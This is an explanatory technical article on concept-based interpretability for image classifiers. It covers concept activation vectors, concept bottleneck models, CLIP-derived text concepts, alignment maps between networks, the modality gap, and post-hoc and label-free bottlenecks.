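# Text-defined concepts in vision models: concept bottleneck classifiers and gradient explanations of existing networks

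## Concept vectors, concept bottlenecks and CLIP

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "zebra". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute long lists of unnamed numbers between the pixels and the label. Concept-based interpretability is the area of machine learning research that connects those numbers to concepts people have words for, such as stripes, wing colour or a bone spur on an x-ray. Early methods needed a collection of example images for each concept. Vision-language models made those images optional because they turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same kind, so the word "striped" is enough to produce a vector. Some researchers use these text-defined concepts to build a new classifier that reaches its prediction through named concepts, while others use the vectors to examine an existing classifier.

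### One image classifier, taken apart

Take ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network whose best-known version learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, zebra among them. Given a photograph x, all the layers but the last boil the pixels down to a vector of 2,048 numbers. These are the features, f(x). The last layer is the class head. For each class it holds one constant and a weight vector as long as the feature vector, and it computes

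z_zebra = w_zebra · f(x) + b_zebra

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the zebra logit. A function called softmax converts the thousand logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. An already trained classifier that someone wants to explain or convert is the target network.

The class head is a weighted sum of 2,048 entries, and it is hard to interpret only because those entries mean nothing to a reader. Training shaped each entry to help tell the classes apart. If the network detects stripes at all, it probably represents them as a pattern across many entries rather than in one.

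### Concept vectors from example images

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to find that pattern. For stripes, an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at some layer (here, the features). The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane. The concept vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues called it a concept activation vector (CAV).

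The target network does not change, and the concept does not have to be one of its classes or appear in its training data. Some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. An analyst can then use the vector to score any new image for the concept, for instance by taking the cosine similarity between the image's features and the vector, which measures how closely their directions agree.

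The meaning of such a vector depends on the images used to build it. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, which they related to the suits and ties a CEO may wear. This association is reasonable but unintended, and less visible regularities in the examples will affect a vector in the same way. Any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector, so they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept a concept only if the results on the class under study were consistent. The choice of random images also matters. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes a variant that uses no random set and averages the activations of the positive examples.

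Each concept requires its own collection of images. An afternoon is enough to collect images of stripes, but collecting images of radiological signs takes a specialist's time. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) give this expense in medicine as their reason for wanting to make vectors from text.

### The original concept bottleneck

Kim's vectors describe an existing network, whereas *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the concepts into the classifier itself. The classifier has two stages. The first maps an image to a short list of predicted concepts, such as "black wing" and "hooked beak", with one number for each. The second computes the class from those numbers alone. They are called a bottleneck because the image can affect the predicted species only through them.

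Each training example consists of an image, its concept labels and its class label. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures. The independent version trains the second stage on the true concept labels, although at test time it will receive predicted ones. The sequential version trains the first stage, freezes it, and trains the second on its outputs. The joint version trains both stages together on a weighted sum of concept error and class error, so the predicted concepts can deviate somewhat from their labels if that improves class prediction.

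They tested this on 11,788 bird photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables for grading arthritis. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did slightly better than an ordinary network of the same kind, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it did worse. The joint version misclassified 19.9% of test images and the sequential version 24.3%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

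The bottleneck lets users intervene by correcting the model's predicted concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value, and the model will recompute the grade. In a simulation, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues distinguish this change in the model's computation from evidence that bone spurs cause arthritis.

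The obvious drawback, which they acknowledge, is the need for concept labels. The bird dataset has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million yes-or-no labels. These were so noisy that the experimenters smoothed them by majority vote, so if more than half the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. Few datasets outside research have such labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reduces the labeling burden by building the bottleneck on the frozen features of an existing network and allowing the concept examples to come from a different dataset. It also shows that, with CLIP, many concepts need no examples.

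### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with two networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), which gives N × N possible combinations of image and text, only N of them genuine. Training raises the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lowers that of the rest. This method, called contrastive training, produces a shared space in which a photograph of a zebra lies closer to "a photo of a zebra" than to "a photo of a fire engine".

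CLIP can then classify images without further training. It encodes the image and the names of the candidate classes, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Radford and colleagues point out that this is still a linear classifier on top of image features, like the class head of the ResNet-50. But CLIP's text encoder computes w_zebra from the word "zebra", whereas the ResNet-50 learned it from labelled images.

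In 2021, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024) note in *Zoom-shot* that later models have surpassed this result by using more data and computation. CLIP did poorly on satellite images, on tumours in lymph-node tissue and on counting objects. Its accuracy also depends on how the class name is phrased. "Crane" alone may mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both; "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. Putting the class name in the template "A photo of a …" added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging the vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5.

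### A concept vector from words alone

The text encoder accepts any phrase, not only class names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use its output for "stripes" as the concept vector for stripes. This takes one pass through the text encoder, whereas Kim's method needs two sets of photographs and a linear classifier. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, also get concept vectors from text, but they insert each phrase into CLIP's prompt templates and average the results. They go beyond single words to phrases such as "red food" and "in a tree". A concept bank, the list of concepts a method may use, can therefore grow to hundreds or thousands of entries with almost no extra work.

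A text-defined concept needs no new images, but it depends on the 400 million CLIP was trained on, and it will be good roughly where many of those show the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP dependable for ordinary visual concepts such as "red" or "thorns" and less so for specialist ones such as the "blue-whitish veil" of dermatology. Ambiguous words such as "crane" are also still a problem. An analyst can see which sense of the word a set of example images represents, but can check a text vector only by looking at which images score high on it.

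A more basic obstacle to explaining the ResNet-50 is that the vector for "stripes" lies in CLIP's space, and its entries do not correspond to the 2,048 features of a network trained without captions. This problem does not arise if CLIP's own image encoder supplies the features. Otherwise, the method needs an alignment map, a layer that converts one model's features into the other's.

### Two things to do with the vector

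Suppose the map exists and we have vectors for "striped", "hooved", "grassland" and a few hundred other concepts. One option is to score every training image against each vector and train a new class head on those scores. The result is a concept bottleneck model. The new head replaces the old weights w_zebra and identifies zebras using a weighted combination of the scores for stripes, hooves and so on. This changes the model's predictions and makes some of them worse.

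The other option leaves the network's weights unchanged. It computes the directional derivative, which is how fast the existing zebra logit would rise if an image's features moved slightly in the "striped" direction. Nicolson and colleagues do this with text-defined vectors. They describe it as "explaining the model in its current state using gradients" and distinguish it from methods that change how the model makes its predictions.

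Kim and colleagues observe that building interpretability into a model may be costly for users who already have one that works well. Koh and colleagues reply, in effect, that an existing network may not contain the concepts that an after-the-fact explanation looks for. When they trained linear classifiers to predict bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations, the error was 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. Even when a concept was recovered well, they had no clean way to change it alone and observe the effect. Tan et al. (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, add that after-the-fact methods are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect the computation that produced the prediction.

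These objections are sound, but they don't settle which method to prefer, because the two methods explain different models. A bottleneck's weights accurately describe how the bottleneck gets from scores to classes. Someone responsible for the decisions of a ResNet-50 already in use learns little directly from these weights, because they belong to a replacement model.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

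The term "zero-shot" blurs this distinction because it has more than one meaning. In computer vision, it usually refers to recognising categories of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues widened it to whole datasets that a model had not trained on. In both senses, the model has no labelled images for the task. Work on concept bottlenecks also uses the term for obtaining concept scores without concept labels.

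Moayeri and colleagues use "zero-shot" in both senses. They classify images by the nearest class-name vector, with no labelled examples of the candidate classes. The term is a little generous in places. In one test, for example, networks trained on ImageNet sort images into coarser groups of ImageNet classes, such as insects and carnivores. They also use the phrase "zero-shot concept prediction" for a test on a dataset called RIVAL10, where they score images against text vectors for its attributes and check the scores against the true attribute labels, which they did not use in training. The scores reached an AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bottleneck on top of those scores classified 93.8% of images correctly, but its linear layer learned from class labels in the ordinary way.

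The same holds for most bottlenecks that rely on CLIP. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit their class head on labelled images whether the concepts come from examples or from text. LaBo, as Tan et al. describe it, keeps CLIP's two encoders frozen but still has to learn a matrix of weights between concepts and classes. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) split the problem into mapping images to concepts and mapping concepts to classes, and note that the earlier CLIP-based bottlenecks all required training on the target dataset. Their own method uses no target training data for either step.

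Nicolson and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say that the approaches of Yuksekgonul, Moayeri and Shipard "focus on zero-shot classification". This is true of Shipard, who aims to give ordinary vision encoders CLIP's ability to classify by name, and partly true of Moayeri. Yuksekgonul's post-hoc bottleneck is zero-shot only in its concepts. Nicolson and colleagues are right that all three approaches change how inference happens.

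| Method | Concept labels | Labelled images of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | needed | needed |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with text concepts (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | not needed | needed |
| Bottleneck on aligned features (Moayeri and colleagues) | not needed | needed |
| Nearest class name in CLIP (Radford and colleagues) | no concepts involved | not needed |
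| Zoom-shot (Shipard and colleagues) | no concepts involved | not needed |
| Zero-shot bottleneck (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | not needed | not needed |

The difference matters in practice when adding a class. A bottleneck with a trained head has no weights for "okapi" until it is trained on labelled okapi images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* that the concept bank may also have to grow, in which case the old head no longer matches its size. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this by computing a class's weights from its description, so a new class can be added with a line of text.

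## Carrying a text concept into a network trained without text

CLIP's text encoder turns "striped" into a vector of 512 numbers (in the version most of this work uses), while a ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 2,048, so their dot product is undefined. The larger problem is that their axes don't correspond, so the dot product would be meaningless even if both vectors had 512 entries. Applying the same rotation to all of the ResNet-50's features and to the weights of its class head leaves its predictions unchanged, so training on class labels does little to determine what each axis represents. CLIP's image and text vectors share axes only because contrastive training compared them with each other.

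The ResNet-50 and CLIP's image encoder both accept any photograph, so running the same photograph through both gives two representations of the same content. A few hundred thousand such pairs are enough to train an alignment map from one network's representations to the other's.

### From the network to CLIP

Write f(x) for the ResNet-50's features and e(x) for CLIP's image vector. Moayeri and colleagues look for a matrix A and a vector b that minimise the average, over training images, of

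‖A f(x) + b − e(x)‖²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, done once for each of the 512 entries in CLIP's vector. Both networks stay frozen, and the training uses neither labels nor captions. Moayeri and colleagues restrict the map to this affine form because a more flexible one could change the content of the features. They rescale both sets of features to the same variance, then train the map for six epochs on ImageNet photographs. A random fifth of the photographs is roughly enough. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same affine regression to connect classifiers to CLIP.

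The text side needs no training. Moayeri and colleagues average the text vectors from seven of CLIP's templates, such as "a bad photo of the …" and "art of the …". For a context such as "in a tree", they also insert each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names so that the average is not biased towards any one kind of object. This gives about 7,000 vectors to average. Using the word "object" in place of the class names gave similar results. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the averaged text vector and A f(x) + b.

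They check their maps on held-out images with two measures. R² is the share of the variation in the destination network's features that the mapped features predict, and it exceeded 0.6 for many of the network pairs they tried. Retained accuracy measures how well the destination network's class head can use the mapped features. They feed the mapped features to that head and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the destination network achieves with its own features. Very different networks align well to CLIP by this measure.

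A particular concept can still get lost when R² and retained accuracy are both high. R² gives more weight to features that vary more, so a concept that changes them only slightly hardly affects it. Retained accuracy covers only the distinctions that the borrowed class head makes, here those among ImageNet's classes, and it depends on the source network as well as the map. Moayeri and colleagues found that supervised vision transformers do even better with other networks' heads, which they attributed to richer features.

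For comparison, they also trained a map directly to classify ImageNet photographs by the text vectors of the class names. It did about 5% better than the regression map on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11% worse on unrelated ones such as textures, colours and shapes. Training a map for one task doesn't require it to preserve information that the task doesn't use.

The choice of training images matters at least as much. Shipard and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to train a map from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to CLIP. Matching the mapped features to the names of car models gave only 5.3% accuracy. Retraining the map on unlabelled photographs of cars raised this to 58.5%. The encoder had not changed, so its features already contained the information and the first map had lost it. Testing radiological concepts therefore calls for a map trained on x-rays,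 like the one Nicolson and colleagues use.

### From CLIP to the network

A gradient explanation needs the concept vector in the ResNet-50's space, because that is where the class head's weights are. Moayeri and colleagues tried training a second map, from CLIP to the network, and applying it to the text vector, but found this less effective. Retained accuracy was also low when CLIP was the source. They suspect this is because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than the features of most networks they studied, and regression is harder with fewer inputs to predict from.

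The results of Shipard and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They trained maps in both directions between CLIP and five encoders. For all five, average accuracy over nine datasets was lower when they moved the text into the encoder's space than when they moved the images into CLIP's. ResNet-18 has 512 features, as many as the CLIP vector has entries, so the shortage of inputs should not apply to it. Yet its accuracy was 23.6% when they moved the text and 32.9% when they moved the images. For DINOv2, which has 768 features, the difference was only about two points. Shipard and colleagues suspect that the modality gap, a property of CLIP itself, is responsible.

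Nicolson and colleagues cannot avoid the reverse direction, so they put more into training it. They train two linear layers together. One, h, goes from CLIP to the target network, and the other, g, goes from the network to CLIP and does the same job as Moayeri's map. With f for the network's features, e for CLIP's image vector and t for a CLIP text vector, the loss is the sum of two parts:

reconstruction: ‖h(e) − f‖² + ‖g(f) − e‖²

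cycle: ‖h(g(f)) − f‖ + ‖g(h(e)) − e‖ + ‖g(h(t)) − t‖

The reconstruction loss trains each map to reproduce the other model's features for the same image. The cycle loss penalizes any change in a vector that is mapped to the other space and back. After training, the concept vector for a phrase is h(t).

Text enters only through the last term, because the ResNet-50 has no sentence vector that the reconstruction loss could compare with h(t). Since g compresses 2,048 numbers into 512, at least 1,536 independent directions in the ResNet-50's space have no effect on g's output, and h("striped") could contain anything along those directions without raising the text term. The text term discourages h from discarding what distinguishes one phrase from another, but it does not ensure that h("striped") lies near the features of striped photographs. The method relies on the image terms for that, and on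 the assumption that a map learned from images also holds for text. When some of the top-ranked sentences for an x-ray classifier looked irrelevant, Nicolson and colleagues named an imperfect h as one of three possible causes, but they could not tell which was responsible.

Shipard and colleagues use nearly the same reconstruction and cycle losses and add a third, which they call prompt-guided knowledge distillation. CLIP compares each training image with 50 general phrases, such as "a photo of a building", and converts the similarities into probabilities. The loss penalises the maps if mapping the image, the text or both changes these probabilities.

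On MobileNetV3, a small network built for phones, reconstruction alone gave an average accuracy of 23.9%. Adding the cycle loss raised it to 28.4%, and adding distillation as well raised it to 29.1%. Adding distillation without the cycle loss lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 22.5%. Shipard and colleagues conclude that a good map has to learn from text as well as images, but this experiment doesn't quite show that, because two of the three terms in the cycle loss involve only images and they added or removed all three together. The benefit could come largely from forcing the two maps to be consistent with each other on images.

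### Detecting a concept and describing it

Moayeri's map also puts a text concept into the network's own space, although nobody trained it to. Let z = Af + b be the mapped features. Leaving out the division by vector lengths that turns a dot product into a cosine, the score for a text vector t is

t · z = t · (Af + b) = f · (Aᵀt) + t · b

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and Aᵀt is a vector of 2,048 numbers, one for each feature of the ResNet-50. Because the last term is the same for every image, projecting an image's features onto Aᵀt gives its score for "striped", up to a constant, so Aᵀt is a detection direction. The vector h(t) also has 2,048 numbers, but it is the regression's prediction of the features that the ResNet-50 would compute for an image whose CLIP vector was t.

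A network with two features is enough to show how such vectors can differ. Suppose the first feature responds to stripes and to grass, and the second only to grass:

f = (stripes + grass, grass)

Detecting stripes requires subtracting the second feature from the first, so the detection direction is (1, −1). But when an image gains stripes and nothing else changes, its features move along (1, 0). If a class head has weights (1, 1), its logit rises by 1 for each unit of stripes, which is the dot product of the weights with (1, 0). The dot product of the weights with the detection direction is 0, which would wrongly suggest that the class does not depend on stripes.

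For the real maps, least squares gives the relation exactly. Measure features and CLIP vectors from their averages, write Σ_f and Σ_e for their covariance matrices (which record how the entries within each vector vary together), and write Σ_fe for the covariance between the two. Then, leaving out constants,

Aᵀt = Σ_f⁻¹ Σ_fe t

h(t) = Σ_fe Σ_e⁻¹ t

The shared term, Σ_fe t, describes how the network's features vary with CLIP's score for the concept. In the example, if stripes and grass occur independently, its direction is (1, 0). The map into CLIP's space multiplies this term by the inverse covariance of the network's features, which subtracts the grass. The reverse map instead corrects for correlations among CLIP's entries. The two directions must coincide if the entries on each side are uncorrelated and vary equally, but trained networks don't behave this way. Training for a few epochs,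 or with a cycle loss, only approximates these formulas, but the two maps still correct for different correlations.

Researchers who build concept vectors from example images already know this distinction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the weights of a linear classifier a filter. Training chooses those weights to separate images with the concept from images without it, and cancelling unrelated variation helps with that. Pahde and colleagues propose using a pattern instead, which is the covariance between the features and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, the pattern has the same direction as the difference between the average features of the two groups.

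To test whether the pattern vectors or the filters were closer to a concept's true direction, they stamped timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions and recorded how each photograph's features changed. This change gave them a known direction to compare against. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the pattern vectors matched it better than the filters did at all 13 convolutional layers. The filters were better at telling stamped photographs from unstamped ones.

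Pahde and colleagues then used synthetic bird images in which a single body part determines the class, so a classifier has to rely on that part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, sensitivity tests with pattern vectors measured this reliance in full, while tests with filters underestimated it. In ResNet-18, both worked equally well. They recommend patterns for measuring sensitivity and suggest that filters may suit post-hoc concept bottlenecks better, since a bottleneck needs accurate detection and its class head can adapt to somewhat inaccurate directions.

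By this reasoning, Aᵀt belongs in a bottleneck, and h(t) is the better candidate for a gradient test. But h(t) is not exactly the pattern, because it includes the factor Σ_e⁻¹. An analyst could compute the pattern itself, Σ_fe t, without an alignment map by scoring a collection of images with CLIP and taking the covariance of those scores with the network's features.

Some recent work goes the other way. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, train Moayeri's map and then differentiate the concept score with respect to the classifier's features. With t scaled to length 1, ẑ for z scaled in the same way and s for their cosine similarity, this gives

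Aᵀ(t − s ẑ) / ‖z‖

This is again the detection direction, apart from its length and the correction s ẑ, which depends on the image. Moving the features this way raises the score for "striped" as fast as possible, but photographs with more stripes do not necessarily have features that differ in this direction. A gradient test along it has the weakness that Pahde and colleagues found in filters.

How much this matters depends on the data. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compute concept vectors from averages, much as patterns are computed. They prove that the result equals that of Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, if the features within each group vary equally in all directions. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones per vector, their vectors were similar to those from trained classifiers and about 46 times faster to compute on average. The similarity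 may be due more to the small samples than to the geometry, since 120 images are too few to estimate the correlations among tens of thousands of activations, and a classifier that cannot estimate those correlations cannot correct for them. An alignment map is trained on around 250,000 images and only 2,048 features, so it can estimate the correlations well, and Aᵀt and h(t) can diverge more.

### The modality gap

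CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Contrastive training only brings a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, and the two are still some way apart. The derivation so far has ignored this gap by treating t, which comes from text, as an image vector.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap in three CLIP encoders and two versions of SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They subtracted the average text vector from the average image vector and found that 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared length of the difference lay along a single direction. An embedding's position along that direction was enough to tell images from text without error. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the difference in averages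 accounts for most of the separation but leaves part of the mismatch between the two distributions unexplained.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations including random initialisation, the contrastive loss, mismatched pairs, too little training and differences in how much information images and captions carry. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), a mechanistic account is still missing.

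For scores computed in CLIP's space, the gap mostly adds offsets. Sharma and Saxena split each vector into its position along the gap direction and everything else. Multiplying an image's position by a phrase's position gives the sum of a constant, an offset for each phrase that is the same for all images, an offset for each image that is the same for all phrases, and the product of their individual deviations. ResNet-50 features passed through Moayeri's map land among CLIP's image vectors, so the same arithmetic applies. A higher raw score for "grassland" than for "striped" is therefore no evidence that the image has more grassland than stripes, because the two phrases have different offsets. Ranking images by a single phrase avoids this problem, though the image offsets remain.

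Removing the offsets has had mixed results. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the images' average position along the gap direction, 27% of CLIP's class predictions changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the full average from images and texts separately raised accuracy by 2.5 points but slightly reduced recall when matching images with captions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) trains maps in both directions and centres the image and concept vectors in this way before using them. This seems a sensible default for concept scores, because scoring concepts resembles classification more than caption matching.

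The gap causes more trouble for the reverse map. Let H be the matrix part of h, and t̄ the average text vector. For any phrase,

h(t) = h(t̄) + H(t − t̄)

Only the second term depends on the phrase. The first is the same for every concept, whether "striped" or "hooved", and is the output of h at a point far from the image vectors used to train h with the reconstruction loss. In a gradient test, this shared term adds the same amount to the zebra logit's sensitivity to every concept. It does not change the ranking of concepts for zebra, which is what Nicolson and colleagues report, but it can change the sign of a single sensitivity and comparisons between zebra and another class. If the analyst first scales all concept vectors to the same length, even the ranking can change.

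Replacing h(t) with H(t − t̄) removes the shared term. It also gives a vector conceptually closer to Kim's original ones, which point from random images towards images of the concept. However, the difference between two phrases in CLIP's space may not be parallel to the difference between the corresponding photographs, and the mismatch that remains after centring is a reason to doubt that it always is.

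### Searching and comparing image collections

Two of Moayeri's applications need only the aligned scores, with no new class head or gradient. One is image search. To find a dog on a beach at sunset, Moayeri and colleagues encode "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately and keep the images that pass a threshold for each. They split the description because they found that CLIP's text encoder gives some words too much weight and often ignores negation. Each threshold is a number of standard deviations, such as three, above the concept's average score. To find an orange cat that is not indoors, they require the "indoors" score to fall below a threshold. Setting thresholds relative to each concept's average also cancels the offset that the modality gap gives each phrase.

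The search works with any encoder that has an alignment map, which is useful if a specialised network represents a collection better than CLIP does. Moayeri and colleagues' evidence consists of retrieved pictures that fit their queries, such as skis without snow or people.

The other application compares datasets. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, and networks trained on ImageNet do badly on it. Moayeri and colleagues scored images from both datasets for "indoors", using a ResNet-50 and its alignment map. The scores for ObjectNet were clearly higher, and the difference was significant under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. The researchers suggest that the operator of a deployed model could track a bank of concepts in the same way and flag any whose scores shift.

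This demonstration is encouraging, but the researchers chose the concept knowing how ObjectNet's photographs were taken. An operator who doesn't know what has changed would have to test hundreds of concepts. Some would shift by chance, and with thousands of images even a trivial shift can be statistically significant, so the size of a shift matters more than its significance. The modality gap can also make the scores for nearly all concepts move together, if the new photographs as a group sit at a different point along the gap direction. Scoring a few unrelated phrases alongside "indoors" would reveal this. Even a genuine shift towards indoor scenes only describes the photographs, so the operator would still have to find out whether the indoor setting causes the network's errors.

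## Training a classifier on concept scores

Concept scores can also be the input to a new class head. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described a simple version, the post-hoc concept bottleneck. Later systems mostly change where the concepts come from or how many of them the head may use.

### Building a post-hoc bottleneck

The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday terms by relations such as "has a" and "made of". Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up each class name and keep the terms linked to it by five relations, which cover its parts, materials, properties, category and any larger thing it is part of. The terms for "truck" include "bumper" and "roof", and those for "dog" include "animal" and "canine". This produced 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 527 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. There were 822 for a third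 task, detecting 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes from the COCO-Stuff collection. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept i into a vector c_i.

The score of image x for concept i is

s_i = f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²

where ‖c_i‖ is the length of the concept vector. This is the projection of the image's features onto the concept's direction, in units that make the score rise by exactly 1 when c_i is added to the features. The formula treats each concept separately, so concepts with similar vectors, such as "animal" and "canine", get similar scores whether or not the image shows both.

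The class head is a linear layer with a weight W_ki for each class k and concept i. Training fits it to labelled images by minimising

classification loss + (λ / NK) × [α Σ |W_ki| + (1 − α) Σ W_ki²]

for N concepts and K classes. The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The rest is the elastic-net penalty, whose strength is λ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty depends almost entirely on the absolute size of the weights. A penalty of this kind drives many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer concepts to read for each class.

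The head never receives f(x) directly, but the whole model is still linear in it. Substituting the formula for the scores gives the logit of class k as

z_k = (Σ_i W_ki c_i / ‖c_i‖²) · f(x) + b_k

The expression in brackets is a class weight vector like those in an ordinary head, except that it must be a combination of concept vectors. The size of the bank determines how much this restricts the model. If the bank has as many independent vectors as f(x) has entries, their combinations can produce any weight vector, and only the penalty keeps the bottleneck from reproducing an ordinary head.

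### Accuracy with text concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared bottlenecks with an unrestricted linear classifier on the same features. The figures are accuracies for CIFAR and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff. Mean average precision reaches 1 when, for every object, all images containing it rank above all images without it.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
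| Original model | 0.888 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from example images | 0.777 | 0.520 | 0.741 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from text | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| Hybrid, concepts from text | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.769 |

Text concepts did better than concepts from example images on all three tasks, but the lists of concepts also differed. The example images covered 170 general visual concepts, while the ConceptNet lists were longer and related to the classes. The results therefore don't show that CLIP's text vectors are better than vectors made from photographs.

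The "original model" in this table is a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on features from CLIP's own image encoder, so the table includes no test of text concepts on a network trained without text. For their non-CLIP networks, they took the concept vectors from labelled images. Accuracy fell from 0.612 to 0.588 for a bird classifier, and AUROC fell from 0.963 to 0.947 for a skin-lesion classifier with only eight concepts. On a second set of lesion photographs, AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this too as matching the original, which seems too generous.

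*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024) largely confirmed that the method preserves accuracy and needs no concept labels, but failed to reproduce the reported gains from editing the model by hand.

The hybrid in the last row is meant to recover accuracy when the concept bank is too limited. After training the bottleneck, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze it and train only a residual predictor, a second linear layer that takes the raw features f(x). This layer adds r_k · f(x), plus a constant, to the bottleneck's logit for class k. On CIFAR-100 the hybrid reached 0.691, one percentage point below the original model.

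We can learn little about the concepts from this recovery, because the hybrid could match any linear head even with a bank of irrelevant concepts. The hybrid is the sum of two linear functions of f(x), so it only needs r_k to equal the difference between that head's weight vector and the bottleneck's. When Midavaine and colleagues extended the method to sound recordings, the hybrid with text concepts recovered most of the lost performance on one dataset (0.603, against 0.558 for the bottleneck and 0.613 for the original). On another it stayed at 0.280, while the original reached 0.670. If that original was a linear classifier on the same features, the residual could have made up the difference, so the problem was probably in the training.

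### Text concepts on a ResNet-50

Moayeri and colleagues built a text-concept bottleneck on a network trained without text. They used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as truck and ship, annotated with 28 attributes. With their alignment map, they scored the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 for each attribute, then trained a linear layer on the 28 scores. The layer reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attribute labels.

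The two are surprisingly close, given that the attribute scores are a noisy substitute for the labels. Their AUROC is 0.8, which means that an image with an attribute scores higher than an image without it about 80% of the time. The scores were most reliable for attributes that name parts and least reliable for colours, and 72% of attributes reached an AUROC of at least 0.75. The gap may be small because a graded similarity carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Some of that information may concern the class rather than the attribute, which would be leakage. The task is also easy for this network, which had already learned to separate finer versions of the same classes when it was trained on ImageNet.

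Moayeri and colleagues explain individual predictions with what they call logit shares. For a class with weights w_i and an image with scores s_i, the share of concept i is

w_i s_i / Σ_j |w_j s_j|

In one case the bottleneck classified a truck as a ship. The concept whose share differed most between the two classes was "blue", which the paper attributes to the sky in the picture and the blue water and sky in many photographs of ships. The shares need some caution because the modality gap gives each phrase its own offset. A raw similarity is generally not zero when the attribute is absent, so part of a concept's share can be the same for every image.

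### Label-free bottlenecks

ConceptNet and RIVAL10's annotations both supply ready-made lists of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated their list with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For each class, they prompted it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They included two examples of the desired output in the prompts and ran each prompt twice to reduce the effect of chance. They report better results with these concepts than with ConceptNet's.

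They then filter the list by deleting phrases of more than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases that get low CLIP scores even on the best-matching training images. The filter on class names rules out explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat", though it depends on a similarity threshold. A phrase can also identify a class without resembling its name. Dogs are the only canines in CIFAR-10, for example, so "canine" identifies that class as surely as "dog" does.

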